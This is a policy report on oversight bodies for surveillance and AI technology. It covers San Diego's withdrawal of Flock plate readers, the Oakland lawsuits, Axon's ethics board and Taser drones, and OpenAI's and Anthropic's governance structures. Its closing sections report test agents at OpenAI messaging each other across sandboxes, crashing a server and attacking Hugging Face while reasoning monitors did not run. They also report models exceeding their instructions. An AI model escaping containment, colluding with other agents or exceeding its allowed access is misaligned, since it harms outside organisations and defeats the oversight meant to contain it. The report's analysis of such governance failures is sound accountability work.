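A San Diego council committee voted on 21 October to end the city's use of Flock licence plate readers, but the full council still had to agree and the mayor could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). The mayor, Todd Gloria, said that month that limiting the readers would be "making life easier for criminals".

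*San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed on 12 November that police had used the system to look for one of their own officers and a civilian woman. The officer had met her on a domestic violence call in February 2025 and later began a sexual relationship with her. Internal affairs investigators had both number plates searched to see whether the two cars had been near each other. The search found nothing, according to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026). Police said that internal affairs had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that the use policy allowed this.

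Council members Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support, and the mayor promised not to use his veto. The council president had brought the annual review forward from December because of the news. On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end its authorisation for the readers. It also voted 5–2 to end the streetlight cameras, and it renewed dozens of other police technologies, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

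By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. Police kept the data they had already saved as evidence, and the city was working with Flock to delete the rest. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers.

### What changed the council's mind

Whitburn, Campillo and von Wilpert had all voted for the readers in December 2025. With the three members who had voted against, they made up six of the nine council members, enough to override a veto. Whitburn changed his position over immigration enforcement, a month before the news about internal affairs, and the other two changed theirs because of that news. Opponents could therefore count on at least four votes before 12 November, but may not have had the five they needed.

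The scandal probably decided the vote, or at least its date, but it could have led to a much smaller change. The police union demanded that the city stop using Flock in non-criminal investigations of staff, and later told its members that the city had agreed, according to The Dispute Index. That limit would have dealt with the specific complaint, but the council ended the whole programme because its members had wider objections, which had been growing for months.

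Campaigners kept raising those objections with the council. Hundreds of people spoke at the December 2025 meeting, most of them against the readers, but the opponents lost. Public opposition therefore wasn't enough by itself, although the reasons Whitburn gave in October were close to what speakers had told him ten months earlier.

The annual review made withdrawal quick and simple because the council already had to vote on the readers. It only needed to move the date, and it acted four days after the story appeared. A council can cancel a contract without such a review, but its members need to find a reason to put the subject on the agenda.

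The board's influence is the hardest to establish. It had advised against the readers in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and the council had gone ahead each time. Whitburn and Campillo explained their change of mind in published statements that don't mention the board. The council also went further than the board had asked. The board wanted police to suspend the readers until they made improvements, and it had apparently accepted the streetlight cameras in April, among 53 tools.

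The board doesn't seem to have known about the internal affairs searches either. Investigators had the plates searched in August 2025, and the board's November memo doesn't mention the searches. By then, police were auditing the system every week and posting the results online, according to OB Rag's *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025). But police thought their policy allowed these searches, so an audit that only checked for breaches of the policy would not have flagged them.

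The board may still have had an indirect effect. It had documented weak audits and improper sharing well before the scandal, which would have made it harder for police to present the internal affairs searches as an isolated problem. On the public evidence, though, the board's role was limited to giving reasons for a withdrawal that others voted for.

### Designing a renewal review

A renewal review needs a fixed date, data on how the agency used the tool, an independent audit, and an approval that lapses unless the council renews it. San Diego had a fixed date and usage data, but only part of the rest.

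| Part | What San Diego had | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A yearly council vote, usually in December | A council vote within 60 days of the board's advice |
| Usage data | Counts of investigations, arrests and recovered cars | The same counts beside citywide totals, plus every non-criminal use |
| Independent audit | Weekly audits by the police | Checks by the city auditor or an inspector general |
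| Approval that lapses | Continued use "contingent" on approval of the annual report | Authorisation that ends on a stated date unless the council votes to renew it |

The timing matters because advice becomes less useful with delay. In 2026 the board voted in April, but the council did not hold its annual vote until November, after a majority had already voted to continue the contract with Flock. A tighter timetable would have put the board's objections before the council when it was deciding whether to continue the contract.

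Usage data need a consistent set of measures, chosen in advance. In April 2025, members of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board complained in the board's *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) that police used few performance measures and applied them inconsistently. The board later asked police to keep arguments in favour of the licence plate readers out of the section describing how they worked. An agency is entitled to defend its tool, but people reading its report need to be able to tell which parts are argument and which are fact.

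San Diego's biggest gap was in auditing. The board wrote that there was no practical independent way to confirm whether anyone else had accessed the plate data, which Flock stored on Amazon's servers. The audit logs probably covered only the police department's part of the system. Flock had supplied an outside audit of its security controls, but it didn't cover privacy, and nobody at the city seemed to be reviewing Flock's audits. The board therefore wanted a signed statement from the company. Such a statement gives the city something to rely on if the company turns out to have been wrong, but it doesn't independently confirm who accessed the data.

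The board could not carry out audits itself. The city had no paid privacy specialists, and the board's audit committee existed to talk to departments and the city auditor, not to do audits, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026). Berkeley attaches audits to its annual technology reports only where police policy requires them, according to the City of Berkeley's *Annual Surveillance Technology Report* (2025).

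An auditor with access to the logs could start with a random sample. If 3% of searches were improper, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. But sampling is a poor way to find rare events, and it would probably have missed a handful of internal affairs searches among all the others. The auditor should also see every search that has no criminal case number, and report to the board the types of use found, including those the policy allows. The council can then decide whether the policy allows too much.

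When approval expires automatically, an agency loses the tool unless it presents its evidence in time, whereas under an ordinary annual report the tool stays in use if the council postpones its vote. San Diego's council came close to this in its 2026 budget by making continued use of license plate readers depend on the annual report. Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review* (2025), a city notice, listed the board's meeting among those at which the report needed approval. The board then advised the council to stop using the readers, but police kept using them. To avoid this confusion, the ordinance should state whose approval is required.

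The main drawback of a lapse is that police could lose a useful tool because the council's agenda was full. The council could be allowed one short extension, such as 30 days, by public vote. Staff time is another problem when a city must review 54 police technologies each year, plus about two dozen from other departments. The board's decision to review the plate readers separately is a sensible response. The council can renew routine tools together and spend its time on the few that people dispute, provided any member can ask for a separate vote on any tool.

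The contract should also allow the city to leave at each renewal without a penalty. San Diego had spent about $3.5 million to install, activate and relocate its streetlight cameras, and the readers cost about $2 million a year to run. Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but council members may find it hard to ignore. San Diego's hardware supplier agreed to remove the equipment free of charge, which lowered the cost of leaving.

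### Enforcement by residents: the Oakland lawsuits

If officials don't enforce the rules, residents can sometimes ask a court to do it. Oakland's ordinance lets anyone sue the city, and Brian Hofer used that right in 2021 to sue over the missing plate reader records. He sued as an individual and as head of Secure Justice, not on behalf of the privacy commission he chaired.

Police eventually admitted that they had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The Oaklandside reported that the records they did release showed police had given the FBI more access to plate scans than their own policy allowed, and had kept scans for two years when the limit was six months. Hofer asked the court to make police release the missing records, delete the old scans and follow the ordinance.

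In October 2022, while the case was open, police and the commission agreed on new rules for the readers, according to the City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022). The city settled the lawsuit in 2024. The agreement also covered infrared cameras, and that March the city scheduled a council vote on amending its terms for them (City of Oakland, 2024).

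Hofer and Secure Justice sued again in November 2025. They alleged that the city had promised in the settlement to follow a revised police order on plate readers, but had violated the order "from the first day it went into effect". They said audit logs showed millions of searches by outside agencies, some federal or from other states (Davis Vanguard, *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers*, 2025). They asked the court to stop Oakland from using the readers. The council approved a new Flock contract a month after they sued, and there appears to be no published ruling in the case.

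These are the plaintiffs' claims, but other evidence supports the one about data sharing. ABC7 Bay Area's *SF and Oakland police illegally shared license plate data with federal agencies* (2025) reported, based on logs, that Oakland had shared data with agencies including the FBI. The police later concluded that some of the regional intelligence centre's searches had broken state law.

The first lawsuit took years and, if the claims in the second are correct, produced a settlement but not reliable compliance. Hofer began asking for the records in 2019, and six years later he was back in court over the same readers. In Marin County, north of San Francisco, residents sued and won a more specific promise. The sheriff agreed to stop sharing plate data with any agency outside California, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A promise like that is easier to check than a general duty to follow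 a policy, because the system's settings and logs show which agencies have access.

A lawsuit can also fail if residents can't show that they were harmed. In July 2026 a San Diego appeals court found that a company's collection of license plate data was not in itself a harm, according to California Courts Newsroom's *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm* (2026). People whose only complaint is that a camera recorded their car may struggle to win damages. An ordinance can make cases easier to bring by treating a missing audit or a late report as a violation, whether or not residents can show that it hurt them.

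The cost of suing is another obstacle. At the San Diego board's April meeting, one resident pointed out that anyone who wants to sue under the ordinance needs a lawyer. Another said that "a law that costs nothing to break is not a law". An ordinance can address both complaints by making the city pay the legal fees of residents who win, and by letting the court suspend a tool until the city produces the missing audit. Suspension is harsher on the police but probably more effective, since a city that faced only an order to produce an old report would lose nothing by delaying.

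State governments can also enforce the rules. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for allegedly sharing license plate data with federal authorities and officials in more than two dozen other states. The state has more money and legal staff than a volunteer like Hofer, but it can pursue only a few cities at a time.

### Cities that ended contracts without a board

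Other places have reached San Diego's result without a board's advice. Mountain View's council ended its Flock contract three weeks after police chief Mike Canfield shut off all 30 cameras, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). Unauthorised searches of the city's data had gone on for more than a year, San José Spotlight (2026) reported. Accounts of the decision mention dozens of residents at the meeting but no review by an oversight board.

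In December 2025, San Diego's council knew about a similar failure and still renewed its license plate readers. Mountain View's council may have decided differently because its network was small and still a pilot, and because its police chief had already turned the cameras off, so the council didn't have to overrule the police. In San Diego, the police chief and the mayor both defended the readers.

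KALW (2026) reports that nine California cities cancelled Flock contracts between January and early August 2026. KPBS counted 20 places across the country that voted in 2025 to disable, reject or end their use of Flock. These decisions are rare. More than 6,000 agencies use Flock's license plate readers, so 20 is about one for every 300, and some of the 20 rejected a new system rather than ending an existing one. Neither count includes which places had oversight boards, so the counts can't show whether a board makes withdrawal more or less likely.

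Councils can also impose conditions without a board's advice. In March 2026 San Jose's council voted unanimously to keep its Flock cameras but scale back parts of the programme, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). Oakland's council did much the same three months earlier, after its commission recommended rejection.

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on whether the city ends a contract or its approval of the technology. Mountain View cancelled its contract with one plate-reader vendor, and residents urged the council not to hire another to do the same job. San Diego withdrew its authorisation for plate readers, so police there would presumably need to go back to the board and the council before using them from any company.

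## Setting up a board inside a company

San Diego's police lost their plate readers because an elected council withdrew its permission, but a board inside a company has no such council to back it. Managers usually appoint its members, pay them, decide what to show them and choose whether to follow their advice. Managers can also close the board and rarely have to tell the public what it advised.

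But members of a company's board can learn about a product before any police force can buy it, and a manufacturer's decision affects far more places than a city's. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), so almost every city has an interest in what their maker, Axon, sells next. Axon's AI Ethics Board advised against two products. Axon held back both, but the second only after most of the board had resigned.

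### Axon's board and its rules

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018. It chose the first members after consulting some of them, and the board then suggested and approved others. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, later chaired the board.

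Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited refused to join, some because members had to sign nondisclosure agreements. More than 40 groups wrote to the new board, asking it to rule out real-time facial recognition on body cameras and to give a central role to people from heavily policed communities. A senior lawyer from one of those groups, EFF, later served on the board.

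Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, up to $15,000 in total, and covered travel costs. Some members refused the money or gave it to charity. Axon also paid the Policing Project, which Friedman directs, $20,000 towards the cost of staffing the board and preparing its report. Of the ties to drug companies, a seat on a company's advisory board was the one most strongly linked to favourable votes on new drugs, but Axon's paid advisers still voted against a product its chief executive badly wanted.

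The board could only advise. Its operating principles were six commitments by Axon. The first was to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them. The others covered information, including how Axon's algorithms worked, what data had trained them and how people might misuse them. Employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team or to a designated board member.

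At first, Axon followed these rules so thoroughly that its presentations left members little time for discussion. Once, members learned about a product shortly before the meeting where they were due to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance and planning meetings around its development schedule.

The nondisclosure agreements let board members discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but members had to keep a product secret if Axon dropped it during development. Outsiders therefore can't count the products that Axon abandoned on the board's advice, although these might be the board's greatest successes.

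### Facial recognition on body cameras

The board's first public advice, in June 2019, concerned software that matches faces captured by a body camera to a database. Members tested the idea on three uses they expected to be less controversial: identifying a driver without a licence, finding a missing person, and spotting someone on a "most wanted" list. Each turned out to be complicated. For example, the members didn't know how often police took drivers to a station just to confirm who they were.

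The board concluded that the technology was too unreliable to justify its use on body cameras. The technology would first have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups. Members also wanted evidence of a real benefit, and public, democratic approval wherever police used it. They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching and to respond publicly to their report.

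Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed not to sell face matching on body cameras "at this time", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). On the scale for coding a board's minutes, this was a block by suspension. It cost Axon fairly little, since the company gave up possible sales but had no finished product to scrap. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product.

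In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and promote legislation to control licence plate readers. Axon also changed how it introduced its own plate readers, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*.

### The vote on Taser-equipped drones

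In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry a Taser closer without putting an officer in danger.

The board spent more than a year on this one use, which members found the most persuasive. They first designed the safest pilot they could, then voted on whether Axon should run it. Their main conditions were:

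- A person would make each decision to fire, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first.
- Elected lawmakers would have to authorise the police force to use it.
- Axon would publish information and video from every incident.
- Axon would be able to disable the weapon if a force misused it.

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies could support conclusions about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, police use of force rose by 10% overall after officers received Tasers, and gun use did not fall, but overall use of force declined after Axon changed its training. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, who may have been more aggressive to begin with. In Las Vegas, officers sometimes used Tasers instead of more serious force, but only in a training exercise.

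In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four in favour pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the past year. They thought a trial in a few cities was worthwhile if it might reduce that number.

The eight members who opposed the pilot were mostly worried about the police agencies that would buy the weapon rather than the weapon itself. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many don't enforce their own rules. The opponents also worried that a successful pilot could lead Axon to sell the weapon widely, and that competitors might then offer versions with fewer safeguards. A pilot in a few well-run forces could not have resolved these concerns.

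This account comes from members who later resigned, but it includes the arguments for the pilot, which one of them had voted for.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to stop mass shootings. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Barrett (2022) describes a concept video in which the drones would sit in school ceilings, in cases resembling smoke detectors, until a trained pilot launched one remotely. Cameras throughout the building would help the pilot find the attacker.

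Board members had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated drones as a response to them, and Axon told them of the plan only shortly before announcing it. Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June, saying Axon had broken its promise to consult them and had embraced the constant surveillance they had warned against for years. They accepted that Axon could reject their advice and had seen it do so before. They thought the plan wouldn't work, because attackers often wear body armour and shut themselves in classrooms. Axon proposed cutting openings in classroom doors to solve the second problem.

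Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser who had voted for the pilot, was among those who left. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not completely thought through. The board had police members, but none of the nine who left gave a police job as their affiliation, so the police members were probably among the three who stayed.

Smith gave his reasons to the Associated Press (Balsamo 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). He was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and he believed the drone could save lives and wanted the public to discuss it. After the resignations, he said it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions.

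Friedman replied that Axon wouldn't have had a drone ready for a couple of years even on its own best timeline, so it had no need to rush. He has the stronger argument on this point, because a few weeks of consultation would have done Axon little harm and the public debate could still have followed.

Axon announced a broader plan despite the board's vote, but paused the project within four days, on the day the nine resigned. The resignations and public criticism led to the pause, though we can't tell which mattered more.

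### Did the drone block last?

Axon formed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of nine community leaders and academics in September 2022, according to Police Oracle's *BWV company to form ethics panel to influence product development*. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found a year later that an Axon executive led it. Axon declined to make the council's members available for interviews, had not put the council's operating principles online, and had apparently removed the old board's reports from its website.

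Axon says in *Our commitment to responsible innovation* that the council evaluates only a limited number of early-stage products a year. The page also offers a year-end report on the council's work in 2023.

Axon kept pursuing armed drones. In January 2023 Smith was still promoting the idea to teachers and policymakers. That July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker whose products include a device that imitates a stun grenade. An Axon spokesperson said in September that the company was still exploring Taser-equipped drones but had none for sale.

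More than four years after the pause, Axon still appears not to have sold an armed drone, and in 2026 EFF described the project as paused. But Axon is now much better placed to make such a weapon. In November 2026 it agreed to become the only seller of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). Axon promotes these drones as a way to reach emergencies faster, not as weapons. Asked about the military, however, Skydio's chief executive has called it "misguided" for a company to forbid customers to arm its drones.

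The board's advice never bound other companies. Campus Guardian Angel, for example, planned tests in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026 of drones that could crash into an attacker or fire irritants. A company's board can restrain only that company, whereas a city's ordinance applies to every vendor.

### The return of facial recognition

Axon held off on facial recognition for about six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras. Up to 50 officers took part, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software looked for 6,341 people with a police warning such as "armed and dangerous" and 724 with a serious criminal warrant. Officers on the street received no alerts, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later.

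In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025), Axon's chief executive called the trial early research, not a launch. He argued that the technology had improved and that police in many countries were already using it. He said Axon would apply what it learned to future evaluations, possibly in the United States.

The 2019 board had set conditions that would have to be met first, but it had never asked for a permanent ban. It is therefore fair to judge Axon's decision by those conditions.

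| What the board wanted in 2019 | Position during the Edmonton trial |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith reported a significant improvement; Friedman called on Axon to disclose its evaluations |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon conceded that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of a benefit | The trial was meant to help provide it |
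| Open, democratic approval | The city's police commission had reviewed the plan three months earlier without objecting; police announced it to the public in December |

The last condition caused the most dispute. Police sent Alberta's privacy commissioner an assessment of the trial the day they announced it. Biometric Update reported that her office warned police they did not have its approval, and that police replied the rules only required them to submit the assessment. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability.

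A fault stopped the trial's matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026 the police still owed their commission a report, which the commission's chair expected before the police took any further action.

Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new advisory council, but he did not say what the council had advised. The old board had promised to reconsider facial recognition once the technology met the board's conditions. By 2025 that board no longer existed, so Axon itself judged whether it was time to reconsider.

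Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle to facial recognition on body cameras. In 2019 the board noted that short battery life prevented cameras from scanning faces throughout a shift. In October 2026 Axon announced a body camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models (Axon, 2026). Axon may not use it for facial recognition, but a company board should expect to revisit old questions when the hardware changes.

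### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Within days, more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

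Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The failure suggests that a company should consult its staff and critics before naming the members. The council never reviewed a product, so it provides no evidence on whether outside advice changes a company's decisions. Axon's board also faced strong opposition at the start, but Axon kept it, and the board published the critics' letter with its first report.

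### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought in 2014, appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its British health business. The business made Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. The reviewers were unpaid and had a budget to commission their own investigations. They could also publish criticism, which made them much freer than Axon's members.

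They used that freedom in annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the 2018 report, they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about how the health business would make money and about its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It said the review panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers lost their role just as the team's relationship with Google, which they had questioned, became closer. Their right to publish couldn't protect the panel from a reorganisation, though nothing indicates that the company moved the team to escape review.

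### Microsoft's internal reviews

A company can also review risky uses without an outside board. Microsoft staff must report a proposed use of AI for review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Employees then advise the team on whether and how to proceed, so they are not an oversight board in the sense used here.

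In its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI, Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 submissions concerned generative AI.

This is far more than the handful of products that an outside board meeting twice a year could examine. But the totals cover all cases received and don't show how many were refused or changed. Microsoft has described refusing one request, from a California police force that wanted real-time facial recognition in body cameras and patrol cars, but one example can't provide a refusal rate. If Microsoft also published how many uses it approved unchanged, approved with conditions and refused, outsiders could begin to judge whether the reviews matter.

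### Notice, publication and resignation

Axon's ethics board had the most influence when it heard about a product early. It gave advice on facial recognition before anyone at Axon was building it into a product, and Axon accepted the advice. The board had more than a year to examine the first drone plan, but almost no time to discuss the school version. The comparison isn't perfect, because Friedman thought armed drones were one of Smith's dreams, while Axon seems to have been less attached to face matching. Even so, a company can more easily drop an idea before its chief executive has announced it.

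A board's right to publish gives the company a reason to take its advice seriously, since the public may learn if the company ignores it. Axon's board members had only part of this right. After they resigned, they could describe the drone project in detail because Axon had already announced it. If Axon had continued the work without announcing it, their nondisclosure agreements would have kept them from discussing it.

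Resignation was the board members' strongest form of pressure. It worked in 2022 because three-quarters of the board left together and issued a joint statement while the press was already covering the story. A single member leaving a little-known board would probably attract much less attention.

Members can use resignation as pressure only once. By leaving, the nine gave up their access to Axon's plans, and the company replaced their board with one that has published less. When facial recognition returned in 2025, Friedman could criticise the trial only from outside. Had the members stayed, they would have kept their access but also lent their names to a company that had just ignored its own rules. Privately threatening to resign may preserve some influence if the company believes the threat.

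### Terms to agree before the first meeting

People have the most bargaining power before they join a company's board, because the company wants to use their names. The following terms address the weaknesses in these cases.

| Term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| At least 60 days' notice before the company announces or tests a risky product, including a new use of an old one | Axon's principles set no minimum notice period |
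| A right to publish advice after a fixed delay, without trade secrets | Axon's members could not discuss products that the company dropped |
| A written public answer to each recommendation | Nobody outside Axon knows what its new council advised on facial recognition |
| A fresh review before the company resumes a product it stopped on the board's advice | The board that opposed facial recognition no longer existed when Axon resumed it |
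| Two years' funding, paid in advance to an independent host that also keeps the board's reports online | The company can otherwise cut off the money or remove the reports |
| Six months' notice of closure or reorganisation, and a final public report | Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers lost their roles by company decision |

The periods in the table are suggestions, and an emergency may justify a shorter notice period. The company should then have to tell the board why, and the board should be free to publish the explanation.

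Nothing in the table gives the board a veto, so the company could still go ahead against its advice. A city considering the product can add some pressure by requiring bidders to hand over any ethics board's advice on it and explain which parts they rejected. A vendor that has no such board, or won't release its advice, would have to say so before the city's own board begins its review.

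## Applying the record to frontier AI

OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt a release, a power Axon's board never had. State attorneys general helped secure that power in 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. The committee's power to halt releases didn't apply because the models were not being released at the time.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

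OpenAI's board of directors set up a committee in May 2024 to advise it on safety. Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The company later made the committee independent and Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired army general and a former Sony lawyer. OpenAI said managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that it and the full board could delay a release.

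In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the change. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to choose the company's directors, and the safety committee now belongs to the foundation. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

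The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice "formally requested" a delay. He said it had also held up other models by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in its review of how well OpenAI has kept the agreements.

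Two formal delays are more than most city boards have on record, but nobody has published which models were delayed, for how long or what OpenAI changed. The delays would count as pending on the scale for coding a board's minutes until the models returned to the committee. The number of releases the committee reviewed is also unknown, so we can't calculate what share it delayed.

The committee's independence is weaker than its legal power. Kolter is the only member of the foundation's board who does not also sit on the company's board. He has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings (Fortune, 2025). The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only the foundation (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one. It had added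 two directors who sit on both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff to help with oversight. The committee's members work part-time, like Oakland's privacy commissioners, but they oversee systems that few people fully understand. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the "safety and security" matters that need the committee's approval, so outsiders can't tell whether managers have bypassed the committee.

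### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. The tests ran AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) inside sandboxes (computer environments meant to be cut off from the internet).

Not For Private Gain gives the sequence of events:

- By 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board.
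- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- Later that month, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI normally uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the software did not run on these tests. The committee's role in the decisions, if any, is not public. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

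OpenAI's rules treat internal use unevenly. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to use, covers models that only employees can use. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and European Union laws, applies mostly to models that outsiders can use. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking the second framework. The rules that carry legal penalties are therefore weakest for the kind of internal testing that went wrong.

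### What California's lawsuit alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that the company assured the public of constant oversight during tests, did not follow its own policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

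No court has ruled on these claims. Testers can have a good reason to remove some protections, because they can't measure how dangerous a model's hacking would be if the model refuses to hack. But the sandbox and the people watching it then have to prevent any harm, and they failed to do so in July.

OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. A volunteer board without subpoena power would probably have received less.

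An OpenAI spokesman said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also had models gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which supports his point about other labs.

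The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, one of which is the foundation whose committee is supposed to oversee safety. If a court found that each defendant committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

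### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions.

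*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) credits the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. This delay cannot be one of the two that Kolter described, because he testified four months earlier. The committee may have been involved without anyone saying so, but the public evidence suggests that staff raised the concerns and management acted on them.

Management also controls those staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but the company says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the people who can raise an alarm still have the same jobs.

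### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose a slower form of control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It announced the trust in 2023 with five trustees who hold no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors, and the number they choose was designed to grow to a majority of the board. They also receive notice of major corporate changes.

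The trust does not vote on releases. Under the safety policy that Anthropic used in 2025, the chief executive and another senior manager decided whether a model was safe enough, then told the board and the trust. In May 2025 the two managers released Claude Opus 4 on the condition that it had stricter safeguards against its use in making weapons, because they couldn't rule out that the model needed them. There is no published account of the trust delaying, limiting or stopping a release.

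Choosing directors can still matter a great deal, since directors can replace a chief executive who takes too many risks. But it is a poor way to settle a dispute about next week's release. The formal right to dismiss a chief executive may also be hard to use. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after employees and investors objected, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

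A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company if the trust behaves badly, but it also lets investors weaken a trust that is doing its job.

### Government testing institutes

In late 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. These are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither institute had the power to block a release when it was founded. Developers share models by agreement, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

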